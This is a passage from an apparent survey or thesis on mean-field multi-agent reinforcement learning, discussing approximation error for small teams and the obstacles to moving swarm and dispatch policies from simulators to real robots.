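so the error is of order $1/N$. With the printed weights and the best crowd around the bar, the extra loss is 0.24 per step for 20 agents, about 8 per cent of the total, and 0.01 for 500. On the shared link, by contrast, packets start to fail as soon as traffic exceeds capacity. This creates a corner in the reward exactly where the planner wants to operate, and the error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Going from 10 senders to 40 therefore halves the share of dropped packets instead of quartering it.

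It is harder to measure how far a policy falls short of the best one for a small team. Running the same policy with different team sizes only shows how well the mean-field limit predicts that policy's reward. Comparison with a better-performing method gives a lower bound on the shortfall. In Formation with 20 agents, IPPO's reward per episode was 12.8 higher than M3FPPO's, so M3FPPO's policy was at least that far below the optimum. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the mean-field approximation and how much from coarse cells or imperfect training.

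M3FPPO trained successfully with 5, 10 and 20 minor agents, and the swarm method worked with 25. Both learn from a simulated team of the actual size, so their training data include the random variation of a small team, and they can learn to leave a safety margin. MFC-K-Q could not, because it learned from the mean-field limit. Its problems below 35 senders are therefore evidence against using a policy learned from the limit on a small team, but not against training a shared policy on the small team itself.

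Differences in who interacts with whom hurt performance more. Alignment was poorer in the Kuramoto task, where each agent keeps the same neighbours, and a controller that received only population statistics failed on the triangles. Apart from those with major agents or two opposing teams, none of these experiments mixed agents with different dynamics or rewards, so they do not test the theorems about several kinds of agent.

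### From simulators to real systems

These experiments ran only in simulators that the researchers wrote for them, and none of the simulators was fitted to recorded data. The numerical chapters of Carmona and Laurière's 2026 monograph also use constructed models, such as a network of computers under attack.

The Manhattan delivery study by Pezzetti and colleagues is closer to an application, but it is still a simulation, and its baseline, shortest-path routing, does not coordinate the vehicles. A company that already has a good dispatch system would learn more from a comparison with such a system. Ride-hailing is another possible application. Anand and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Li, Qin and others that applied mean-field multi-agent learning to dispatching ride orders.

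Some of the assumptions in the swarm tasks would not hold for physical robots. In Aggregation, simulated agents can occupy the same point, but two hundred round robots with a diameter of 10 centimetres cannot fit into a circle with a radius of less than about 74 centimetres. The robots would also block one another on the way, and a collision depends on which two robots meet, not on the share of robots in an area. Cui and colleagues list physical collisions among the practical constraints that future work should add.

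Training on the real system would also be slow. One update of M3FPPO uses 24,000 steps of the whole team. At one step per second, collecting that data would take 6.7 hours, and most small drones would need many battery changes to fly that long. Robots would therefore have to learn in a simulator first. Differences between the simulator and the real swarm would add an error that none of the $1/\sqrt{N}$ bounds includes and that does not shrink as the swarm grows. For example, if every real robot moves 10 per cent more slowly than its simulated version, the swarm will arrive late whether it has 100 robots or 10,000.

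The population distribution is also hard to measure on real systems. MFC-K-Q and the major-minor policies need the current distribution at every step, and the simulator provides it exactly and without delay. Jeloka and colleagues tested communication with simulated Gaussian noise and found that the reward changed by at most 5 per cent. But a lost radio link or a sensor that fails in bad weather affects many agents at once, so the resulting errors behave like common noise.
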